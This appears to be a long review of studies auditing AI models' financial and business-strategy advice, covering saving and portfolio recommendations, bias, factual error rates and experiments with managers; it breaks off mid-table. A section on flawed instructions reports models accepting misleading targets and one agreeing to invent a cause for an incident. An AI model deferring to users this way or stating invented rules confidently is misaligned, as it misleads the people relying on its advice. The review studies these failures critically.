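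The size of the improvement depends on how long people follow the advice. Following it for one year would raise the respondents' average stock holding by about 5 percentage points. The gap reaches 40 points only when simulated people have followed the advice every year since they were 22, which few real people would do. The simulation also leaves out housing, insurance and borrowing, so its savers have fewer claims on their money than most households. Still, both comparisons show an improvement, and Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

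The advice was weaker on the details. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the recommended retirement withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb, but under the theory retirees should spend their savings faster. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage. Most had enough savings to cover the gap, and under the theory their spending should barely fall.

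GPT-5.2 also seldom recommended rebalancing, which means buying and selling assets to restore the intended mix. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks rise by 50%. Stocks now make up 69% of the portfolio, up from 60%, so the client is taking more risk than planned. GPT-5.2 tended to say where to put new savings and leave existing savings where they were.

Choukhmane and colleagues summarised the saving advice by calculating how patient a person would have to be to save that much without being told to. Economists usually assume that people value spending next year slightly less than spending now. The advice fits someone who values spending next year 3.4% more than spending now. High targets may make sense if people usually fall short of them, but anyone who followed the advice exactly would save more than the usual assumption justifies.

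Some of these flaws came from the way people asked. The researchers also tried a structured prompt that listed all of a person's finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for life-cycle planning. With this prompt, the advice contained fewer round numbers and recommended better use of savings after a job loss, but it still didn't include rebalancing.

### Differences between clients and between chatbots

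To see how much the way people ask affects their advice, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with questions from one group at a time, keeping everyone's luck the same. Women's questions led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks. People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong also ended up with 4.1% less than those who got them all right. People who had not used AI for financial advice ended up with 5.7% less than those who had, because the model told them to save less.

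To separate the effect of the question from that of the client's sex, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to questions that didn't reveal the writer's sex. In a single year, a woman's question with a woman's label led to 1.5 points less in diversified stocks than a man's question with a man's label. About 1 point of this gap came from what the women had written. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, women were more likely to use words such as "family" and "grocery", and men "strategy" and "crypto". Someone who writes about groceries may well need more cash, so that part of the gap isn't necessarily bias. The remaining half a point came from the label alone and is harder to defend. Labels for race had no detectable effect on the recommended portfolios.

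*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia test that gave seven chatbots three scenarios, varying only the client's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people with the same finances. Advice also differed between chatbots. Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500, about $10,000 more than the average for the others, and Gemini recommended seeing a professional instead of giving an amount to invest.

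Peat doesn't say how many times the researchers asked each question, which matters because the same chatbot can answer the same question differently. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 identical questions five times, the recommended stock holding typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). That is several times the gender gap they measured, so a difference between two single replies may be chance. They could detect the gap only because they averaged over thousands of replies.

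All seven chatbots agreed that retired people should withdraw 4% of their savings a year. Peat presents this as sound, traditional advice, but Choukhmane and colleagues count it as a departure from theory.

### How much one answer decides

A model's reply can mention a client's age, debts and children even if none of them affected the recommended portfolio. This can't be seen in a single reply, so Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, compared many. They invented 1,000 clients whose details varied independently, so a 30-year-old was as likely to be rich as a 70-year-old, and had four OpenAI models divide each client's money among 20 products.

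Next, Ross and Lo fitted a statistical model that predicted the percentage in each type of asset from the client's details. The fitted model gives each detail a share of the predictive weight, and the shares add up to 1. The concentration measure squares these shares and adds them up:

concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

If ten details matter equally, each has a share of 0.1 and the concentration is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If only one matters, the concentration is 1. The concentration was 0.780 for the percentage in stocks that GPT-4o recommended. Nearly all of that came from the client's stated risk tolerance, which had 88.2% of the weight and so contributed 0.882², or 0.778.

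Newer models used more of the information. Risk tolerance accounted for 55.3% of the weight in GPT-5.4's stock allocations, and the client's existing liquid assets best predicted how much cash it recommended. Requiring the models to search the web made portfolios more diversified, but it also made three of the four models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice depends on a client's capacity to bear risk as well as their willingness to take it. A client who is happy to gamble but needs the money in two years is willing to take risk but can't bear it. Their criticism is fair for a model that gives one answer 88% of the weight, but 55% is harder to judge because nobody knows the right figure. The figure also depends on the clients in the test. Ross and Lo spread them evenly from conservative to aggressive, and if their attitudes had been more alike,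 risk tolerance would have explained less of the difference between portfolios.

### Asking the same person twice

Relying heavily on one answer is riskier if people don't answer consistently. A US survey asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four options from "substantial" to none. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% chose a different option the second time.

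They took 800 of these households and asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They asked once with the household's 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, keeping every other detail the same. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all the households, it moved by an average of 10 to 16 points.

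Random variation explains little of this, since repeating an identical prompt changed the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The GPT-5.2 simulation showed more variation, probably because Choukhmane and colleagues used ordinary people's questions and free-text replies, while Bakshi and colleagues gave the models a complete profile and asked for a single number.

In another test, the researchers described 100 households to the models, varying each household's answer to a risk question from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its members' age or wealth. When it was 10, the seven models recommended an average of 85% in stocks for people under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over. A change in answer can therefore shift the recommendation more for younger people, who also changed their answers more often in the survey.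 Among the 800 households, the recommended stock share moved by an average of 20.4 points for those under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over.

### How much the advice should move

Advice should change somewhat when a client's answer about risk changes, because the client's attitude may really have changed. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much it should change with a standard method for test scores. An unusually high score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability is closer to what other information about them would predict. The same applies to an unusual answer about risk.

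The calculation needs two numbers. One is the answer's reliability, which is the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers, 0.47. The method treats this as the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting attitudes, and the other 53% as noise. The second number is how much of the variation the client's other details, such as age and wealth, can predict, which is 21%. That leaves 79% of the variation unpredicted, of which 47 − 21 = 26 points reflect real attitudes:

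discount = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

So an adviser should move only about a third of the way from the answer a client's details suggest to the answer the client gives. For example, if the four answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and a client's details suggest a 2 but the client chooses 3, the best estimate of the client's attitude is 2.33. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its advice by 26.7 points for each step on this scale. If it had discounted the answers this way, it would have moved its advice by about 9 points per step.

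This comparison would be unfair if the models already allowed for unreliable answers, so the researchers tested this by telling them that answers to this question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded to the answer about as strongly as before, and the other two, both Claude models, responded somewhat more strongly. If each model's response after being told this reflects its own standard for how advice should depend on attitude, the models adjust their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the answer's reliability justifies.

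The size of this excess is uncertain. The financial crisis came between the two surveys, so some people probably changed their minds, which would make the answer more reliable than 0.47 suggests. In a separate study with no crisis, the correlation after six months was 0.57, which reduces the excess to between 1.8 and 2.4 times. If the reliability were 0.8, higher than for any single question of this kind that the researchers know of, six models would still move too much, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right.

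### A warning or a question

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the answer is unreliable. For six of the seven models, this reduced the average movement by 4.0 to 8.7 points, but it also shifted the advice for all clients towards a moderate portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%, which contradicted a clear instruction from any client who meant it.

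Adding three more questions about investing didn't clearly help, because it made each person's advice change less but also made different people's portfolios more alike. Averaging the answers to several questions that measure exactly the same attitude might work better. In theory, using three such questions would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, but Bakshi and colleagues didn't test this.

A human adviser who noticed a change in a client's answer could ask about it. The researchers tested this with 200 of the households and fixed the analysis before they collected any replies. Each model saw the client's previous answer and a new one that was one step away from it. In one version, the adviser asked about the change and the client said the new answer was a mistake. In another, the client said the change was deliberate. The table shows the average for the seven models.

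| What the adviser did | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, relative to advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Advised after a warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asked about the change first | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning halved the model's response to both mistakes and real changes because, unlike the question, it gave the model no way to tell them apart. Putting the question and the client's reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the benefit came from the extra information.

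This is close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and wrote unambiguous replies for the clients. A real chatbot may not ask, and a new user has no previous answer for it to ask about. Users could get some of the benefit by explaining why they chose an answer, or by asking how the advice would change if they had chosen the next one up or down.

### What counts as a wrong answer

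Many questions about money, such as how much someone can pay into a pension before tax is due, have factual answers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes how Saturn, a UK company that sells technology to financial advice firms, tested AI models on such questions. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, and found that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time. Saturn has a commercial interest in that result because its customers compete with free chatbots for clients.

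An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a question had eight required items and a model included each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would include all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which happens to be the pass rate that Saturn reported.

Randall gives enough detail to estimate what happened in a typical 1,000 answers:

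| Result | Answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Passed | 430 |
| Failed for leaving something out | about 316 |
| Failed for stating an invented rule | about 35 |
| Failed for using out-of-date rules | about 13 |
| Failed for other reasons | about 206 |

More than half the failures were therefore omissions. Some omissions are serious, since a reader could lose an entire tax relief if the answer explains it correctly but leaves out the deadline. Others may be trivial, but both kinds count equally in the pass rate. Invented rules are usually worse than omissions, and about one answer in 29 contained an invented rule. Randall also reports that wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as correct ones, so readers had no sign that they needed checking.

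The differences between models are more informative than the 57%, because Saturn marked every model the same way. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, and people who can't afford an adviser probably rely more on the free ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time overall but only 33% on hard questions, which involved several interacting tax rules.

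Which?, a consumer organisation that sells no such products, put 40 questions to six AI tools in September 2025. It also found a worrying number of inaccuracies, though only some of the questions were about money.

### Too much risk or too much caution

Audits differ on whether the portfolios that models recommend are too risky or too cautious. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann found them too risky in *Biased echoes* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the client's age and appetite for risk, and requested a table of named products with ticker symbols. They compared the portfolios in the 270 replies with a Vanguard fund that holds stocks from around the world.

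The recommended portfolios had over 93% of their stocks in the United States, compared with 59% for the fund. More than half the money went into single stocks or actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and usually charge more. The portfolios had higher fees than the fund and held more of the stocks investors had recently traded most. Because about 95% of the replies included a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult an adviser, the disclaimers don't help a reader decide which replies to doubt.

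King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares how 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven ready-made portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. Over 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious model's choices and £230,700 under the average adviser's. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. These are projections from assumed returns, not results that investors actually earned.

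The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of risk. Winder and colleagues mainly measured how concentrated and expensive a portfolio was, while the King's study measured where it stood on a scale from safe to risky. A portfolio with 70% in cash and the rest in three American technology companies would be both too cautious and too concentrated. The King's study couldn't have detected the concentration, since the models had to choose from a fixed list of portfolios.

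The choice of benchmark can also make conventional advice look risky. The Vanguard fund holds only stocks, and Winder and colleagues count heavy investment in any one sector as a risk, even if that sector is government bonds. Copilot put over 46% of cautious clients' money into government bonds, mostly through bond funds. These funds are a conventional choice for such clients, but they raised Copilot's measured risk.

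The wording of a prompt also affects the advice. Asking for ticker symbols may encourage a model to name individual companies. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the US share fell to about 80%, and trend-chasing was no longer clearly different from the fund's. Asking only for no management fees had much less effect, and 48% of the money still went into single stocks or active funds. The same change of prompt can affect models differently. In *Financial advice behavior*, an earlier version of the King's study, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite with and without a description of the human adviser they were replacing. Removing the description brought GPT-4o's choices closer to the human advisers' and made Gemini's even more cautious.

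The advice also depends on which model gives it. Winder and colleagues' main results date from the time of ChatGPT 3.5, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same faults. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 put nearly all its stock recommendations into diversified funds. This suggests progress, but those clients had asked in their own words and rarely wanted specific products. The models in the King's study chose differently even though they all saw the same clients and the same seven portfolios. Some newer models took more risk than the human advisers, while one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers. Measuring how much the model matters would require giving the same models both kinds of prompt and scoring them against both benchmarks, which none of these audits did.

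### Human advisers on the same tests

A model can match human advisers and still give bad advice. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that advisers who owned more stocks also held more for their real clients, and that those whose own portfolios were riskier were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, even when the prompt described the adviser's own investments. Gemini showed a strong effect, which disappeared when the researchers removed that description. The advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, well before the models did. They also aren't typical of the advisers most people would see, since more than a third of their real clients had over $30 million.

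If someone changed a client's risk answer, as Bakshi and colleagues did with the models, human advisers might change their advice less than the models did. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rumpf and others in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as that of professional and lay advisers. Humans would then pass on less of the noise in a client's answers, but possibly because they pay less attention to the client. In a 2017 study that Bakshi and colleagues also cite, advisers often gave similar portfolios to people with different profiles. Choukhmane and colleagues cite two studies that found human advisers also give men and women different advice.

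Human advice also costs more. The King's projections imply growth of about 4.3% a year for the average adviser's portfolio and 3.2% for the most cautious model's. An annual fee of 1.03% would cancel the difference, and King's Business School describes 1% as typical. This comparison includes no fee for the model's portfolio. A human adviser's fee, however, usually covers more than choosing among seven portfolios. It may also pay for help with tax or reassurance when markets fall.

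Most people have no financial adviser to compare a chatbot with. Baeckström and Matkovskyy put the share of adults who use one at 10% in the UK and 27% in the US. For everyone else, the alternative to a chatbot may be deciding alone. A third of the people who wrote questions for GPT-5.2 owned no stocks.

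## Audits of the strategic advice that models give

Auditors can compare investment advice with a low-cost global stock fund, but strategic advice has no such benchmark because every firm's case is different. The results of a strategy also take time to appear, and they partly reflect luck, rivals and execution. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, lists how to measure success among its open questions.

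Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. Some vary the facts of a case, as in the audits of investment advice. Others compare a model's judgements with those of experts, or have the model run a simulated company and score the results by computer.

### Seven either-or choices

The best-known audit is Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*. They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, to choose between two opposing strategies, and ran each test 50 times. There were seven such choices:

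- explore new markets or exploit the existing business
- centralise or decentralise authority
- favour short-term or long-term performance
- compete with rivals or collaborate with them
- pursue radical or incremental innovation
- differentiate (sell something distinctive at a higher price) or commoditise (sell a standard product at low cost)
- use technology to augment workers or to automate their jobs

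Nearly all the models favoured differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They clearly differed only on whether to explore or exploit. Romasanta and colleagues call this tendency to recommend fashionable ideas "trendslop". They attribute it to the training text, which contains far more posts about unique products than about efficient supply chains. That is plausible, but they describe no test of it, such as giving the same strategies less appealing names.

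They then ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts and more than 15,000 with different business contexts, all on ChatGPT. In the prompts, they told the model that it was the manager, demanded pros and cons, promised a reward for success or reversed the order of the options. The contexts included banks, hospitals, tech start-ups and a construction company, described in varying detail.

| What changed | Effect on the share of favoured answers |
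|---|---|
| Prompt, for differentiation and augmentation | Fell by less than 2% |
| Prompt, for the other five choices | Moved by 22% on average, up or down |
| Order of the options alone, for those five | Fell by 19% |
| Business context | Moved by 11% on average, up or down |

### When a constant answer is a mistake

Giving the same answer 50 times to the same vague question isn't evidence of bias. Romasanta and colleagues say that a neutral model would choose each option about half the time, but a good adviser would always recommend whichever option is more likely to be right. Suppose 60% of firms do better by differentiating, and the prompt gives no clue about which kind of firm is asking. An adviser who always recommends differentiation will be right 60% of the time. One who recommends it at random in 60% of cases will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and one who splits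 the answers evenly will be right half the time.

The context trials are a better test, but the article doesn't say which contexts called for which strategy, and knowing that a firm is a bank or a builder isn't enough to tell whether it should compete on price. A movement of 11% was far too small if half of the contexts called for low costs, but it may have been about right if hardly any did, so we can't tell from the 11% how often the advice was wrong.

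Matched cases would better test whether a model's advice depends on the facts of the business. For example, one cement maker might have the lowest costs in its region and customers who buy only on price, while another has a patented cement that sets in half the time. A model that recommends differentiation to both isn't using those facts.

The labels may also have biased the answers. The article describes commoditisation as accepting "price-taker status", meaning that the firm cannot set its own prices, which few managers would choose. Yet the article's examples of success with this strategy are Walmart and Costco, which compete on low costs and are hardly price-takers.

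The order effect is harder to excuse, because the order of two options has nothing to do with the firm. For five of the seven choices, some of ChatGPT's recommendations depended on which option came first. Managers can check for this by asking again with the options reversed and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

The preferences appeared in models from several developers, so they aren't a quirk of one product. The preferences for differentiation and augmentation also persisted through every change of prompt in the study. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to junior consultants but did not test any consultants. Fortune (2026) suggested that the problem may predate AI, and only a human comparison group could show whether models follow fashion more than people do.

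### "Do both"

Managers rarely make an adviser choose between two words. When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation and low costs, a pattern they call the hybrid trap. The two strategies need different capabilities, and strategy scholars have long warned that a firm attempting both can end up "stuck in the middle", with neither the lowest costs nor the best product.

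This criticism is stronger for some of the choices than for others. Most firms have to run their existing business while looking for the next one, which management scholars call ambidexterity. Advice to do both is useful if it makes a trade-off. "Spend 80% of the research budget on the current product and 20% on the new one, and stop if no customer has signed by June" tells the manager how to divide the money and when to stop, while "Balance innovation with efficiency" leaves both decisions open.

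### Ambiguous instructions

A model can't respond to facts that the prompt leaves out. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business scenarios and planted three of four types of ambiguity in each. They gave four models definitions and examples of the types, then asked the models to name the three present. The table shows how often the best and worst models found each type.

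| Type | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | "Should we invest in social media marketing next quarter?" (for which product?) | 100% | 87% |
| Vague terms | An "efficient" supply chain | 100% | 96% |
| Contradiction | Policy is to pay suppliers at once, but the accounts show 90-day delays | 95% | 95% |
| Unclear wording | "All new and underperforming channels" (both at once, or either?) | 86% | 55% |

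Overall, Gemini found 95.6% of the ambiguities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 83.3%. These scores overstate the models' ability because each scenario contained three of the four types of ambiguity. Naming any three types finds at least two of those present, and random guessing scores 75% on average. The task was in effect to identify the absent type. The scores imply that Gemini did this in 26 of the 30 scenarios, Claude in 23, GPT-5.1 in 19 and DeepSeek in 15, compared with seven or eight for guessing.

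The prompts also hinted that there was something to find, which a manager who just asks for a decision would not do. In one scenario, a company must decide how to launch an AI companion to which test users have become deeply attached. Its constitution forbids features that create dependency, an investor wants maximum daily use, and much depends on an upcoming AI Safety Summit. Gemini recommended usage limits and warnings, partly because they would fit the summit's "likely outcomes", although the prompt did not describe those outcomes.

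Three management academics then answered the clarifying questions that Gemini had written, and Gemini decided each case again with one ambiguity left and with none. Claude scored the decisions from 1 to 5, and the average for respecting the constraints rose from 3.15 with all the ambiguities in place to 4.53 with none. Some of that gain follows from the clarification itself, since a clear constraint is easier to respect and to score. Scores for the reasoning and for whether an executive would agree with the decision also improved. In the AI companion case, though, the recommendation stayed the same, with firmer reasons and a 30-day deadline in the clarified version.

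Clarification had no detectable effect on how actionable the advice looked. Plans based on guesses seemed as ready to carry out as those based on facts, so a manager can learn little from a detailed list of next steps about whether the model had enough information. This evidence is limited because nearly every plan scored close to the maximum. When 16 practising managers rated ten of the decisions, they gave an average of 4.58 out of 5, while Claude gave 3.53. But the managers barely agreed about which decisions were better, and the average correlation between pairs of managers was 0.16.

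### Flawed instructions

Sycophancy is especially dangerous in strategy because the person asking often has a favourite plan and the authority to carry it out. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested for it by adding a flawed instruction to three of the clarified scenarios.

| Instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
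| Move half of bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100% | Objected, then complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invent a cause for an incident to meet a customer's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

DeepSeek's reply to the last instruction included firing the whole night shift "to demonstrate decisive action".

Twelve replies are enough to show that a failure is possible, but too few to show how often it happens or to rank the models reliably. It's also unclear how much of this is sycophancy. A model that accepts 100 users as broad adoption may be deferring to the user, or it may have failed to detect the problem. To separate the two, researchers could present the same target to the model as a rival's plan and ask for criticism. If the model then objected, it had been deferring to the user.

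The second instruction isn't strictly impossible either, although Ozturk Birim and colleagues call it impossible. Bottle sales can hold steady after 500 of 1,000 bottle customers switch to tubes if 500 new customers arrive or the remaining ones buy twice as much. GPT-5.1 pointed out the conflict and then redefined the goals so they could be met, which the researchers scored as a weak challenge. Some managers would find that response more useful than a refusal to proceed.

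### Pooling many judgements

AI models evaluate strategies better when they compare them and many of their answers are combined. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had models from five developers judge which of two business models in the same industry was more likely to succeed. They used 60 business models written by AI and 60 from a competition, and compared the resulting rankings with human experts' rankings.

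The AI models' single judgements were poor. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of the study, reports how often an AI model picked the same winner from a pair of business models after their order was swapped. The share ranged from 80.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 29.9% for GPT-3.5, depending on the prompt and the set of business models. Tossing a coin each time would give 50%. A lower figure means that the AI model often chose the first or second position regardless of which business model was there.

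Pooling judgements across models, prompts and assumed roles, such as founder or investor, gave much better results, with scores that correlated at about 0.67 with the experts'. The pooled first choice matched the experts' in five of ten industries for the AI-written business models and four of ten for the competition entries. Each industry had six candidates on average, so random choices would be expected to match in fewer than two industries. People without expertise matched the experts in two industries for the AI-written business models.

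Pooling judgements works because independent errors tend to cancel. If each judgement is right 60% of the time and the errors are unrelated, a majority of 25 will be right about 85% of the time. Asking in both orders also cancels a preference for whichever option comes first. But pooling doesn't remove a preference that all the models share. If they all lean towards differentiation, as the models tested by Romasanta and colleagues did, the majority will lean the same way, and the shared bias will look like a consensus.

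Models can also write plans that investors like. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans from applicants to a European start-up accelerator, which funds and mentors young companies. They gave GPT-3.5 each applicant's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. About 250 people with investment experience then rated the two versions without knowing which was which. The model's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, but only because they beat the plans that the accelerator had rejected. They scored about the same as the plans it had accepted.

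Both studies used expert opinion as the standard, and neither measured whether the businesses succeeded. If experts favor the same fashionable ideas that models learn from their training text, experts and models could agree and both be wrong.

### Models in charge of a simulated company

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a simulation that measured outcomes, a car-industry game in which AI beat human participants on market share and profitability but coped badly with unpredictable events. According to the researchers' account, reproduced in The Lowdown Blog (2024), the AI was compared with only four people, two top students and two executives. GPT-4o outperformed them on nearly every measure, but the game's virtual board fired it sooner than it fired the students. TechSpot reports that the researchers' own start-up designed the game.

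In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) ran a larger test with 34 models. Each model managed a battery maker for up to eight simulated years, setting prices, sales forecasts and research spending. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one brings in the rest. Sales of the old technology fall around the fourth year, while the new one pays off only after several years of steady investment. Players who ignore the new technology decline, and those who rush into it run out of money. The best results usually come from funding both, so "do both" is the right answer in this game.

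Business schools use the game widely, so models might already have known how to win it. Allen and McDonald asked six models about the game, and four could describe it in detail. The researchers therefore changed the names of the company, products and markets. After that, none of the six could give relevant advice about the game.

Each run's score was the average of total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each scaled from 0 (the worst run) to 1 (the best). Several models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average score of 249 MBA students. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below it. GPT-5 made good profits from the old technology but spent little on the new one, in one case pausing all research on it.

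Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how the goals are weighted. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, and another scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.67 to 0.43, but the first would win if profit counted for more than about 70% of the total. The standard prompt didn't tell the models which goal mattered most. When Allen and McDonald told them to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved slightly, while o3-mini overspent on it and did much worse. The students are also a rough comparison, because they had been studying this dilemma and played at home, where some may have used AI.

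GPT-5's caution is surprising because it was one of the models in the *Harvard Business Review* audit, which found a near-universal preference for the long term. But when given a budget and a profit line, GPT-5 cut long-term research. A model's answers to general questions about strategy may therefore be a poor guide to the plan it would draw up from a firm's accounts. Allen and McDonald ran their newest models in December 2025, so their results can't show whether the models of late 2026 are still as cautious.

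## Experiments with managers, consultants and entrepreneurs

Researchers test whether managers follow a model's advice, and whether it helps them, by randomly giving some people access to a model and comparing their decisions with those of people without it. The best-known of these experiments involved executives forecasting a share price, consultants working on a client's problem, and small-business owners in Kenya.

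### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, describe an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, sets out the steps:

1. Each participant saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead.
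2. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone.
3. Everyone submitted a revised forecast.

The two groups started with similar forecasts. Those who consulted ChatGPT then raised theirs by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. When the month ended, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones, and the discussion group's were more accurate.

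The researchers also treated forecasts with decimals, such as $142.37, as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can know a share price to the cent a month ahead. Such forecasts became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after they talked to peers.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer five explanations. Nvidia's price had risen a lot, and ChatGPT, which had no live market data, probably encouraged executives to expect more of the same. Its detailed and confident replies impressed many of them. Access to a sophisticated tool may also have made them feel they knew more than they did. ChatGPT doesn't get nervous, as a person might when looking at a steeply rising chart. In the discussion groups, people heard other views and toned down their own to avoid looking naive.

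The experiment didn't test these explanations separately. The first has some support, since GPT-4o put heavy weight on the latest returns when Chen and colleagues had it rank stocks. But GPT-4o was also too optimistic about stocks in general, and either tendency would raise people's forecasts for a rising stock. A test with a falling stock could separate the two, because a model that extends trends would lower people's forecasts, while a generally optimistic model would raise them.

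### One stock and one month

The accuracy result is weak evidence, even with 300 forecasts, because everyone who made a forecast on the same day was predicting the same closing price a month later. The forecasts therefore amount to very few tests of the market, perhaps only one. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $140, the ChatGPT group would have moved to $145.11 and the discussion group to $137.80. The table shows how far each average would be from two possible prices.

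| Price a month later | Error of first forecast | Error after ChatGPT | Error after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $138 | $2.00 | $7.11 | $0.20 |
| $146 | $6.00 | $0.89 | $8.20 |

The first row matches what the researchers found. In the second row, the executives and their conversations are the same, but ChatGPT does much better. The ranking changes once the price ends more than about $1.46 above the first forecast, and Nvidia's stock often moves by several times that in a day. If the price had jumped, the researchers might have concluded that peer pressure makes executives too timid. A proper comparison of the two methods would need many stocks, including some that had been falling, over many months.

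The finding about confidence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the market did. The researchers assigned people at random, so the difference between the groups very likely came from whom or what they consulted. But the precision of a forecast is an indirect measure of confidence. An executive who copies $142.37 from a chatbot may feel no surer than one who writes $140, and a group reconciling several opinions may settle on a round number. Asking everyone for a 90% prediction interval before and after the consultation would have shown directly whether ChatGPT made them more certain.

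The design also compares people who used ChatGPT alone with people who talked to each other, so it can't show what happens when a team discusses a chatbot's forecast. Parra-Moyano and colleagues nevertheless recommend such discussions.

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

A much larger experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, following a working paper released in September 2023. The 758 participants made up about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. They had a reason to try hard, because the firm told supervisors who was in the top 20%, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counts towards bonuses.

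About half of the consultants worked on a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The other half advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands had the most potential for growth. Within each half, the researchers randomly gave some consultants no AI, some GPT-4, and some GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it.

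| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Clothing case: correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Clothing case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Clothing case: quality of the argument (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

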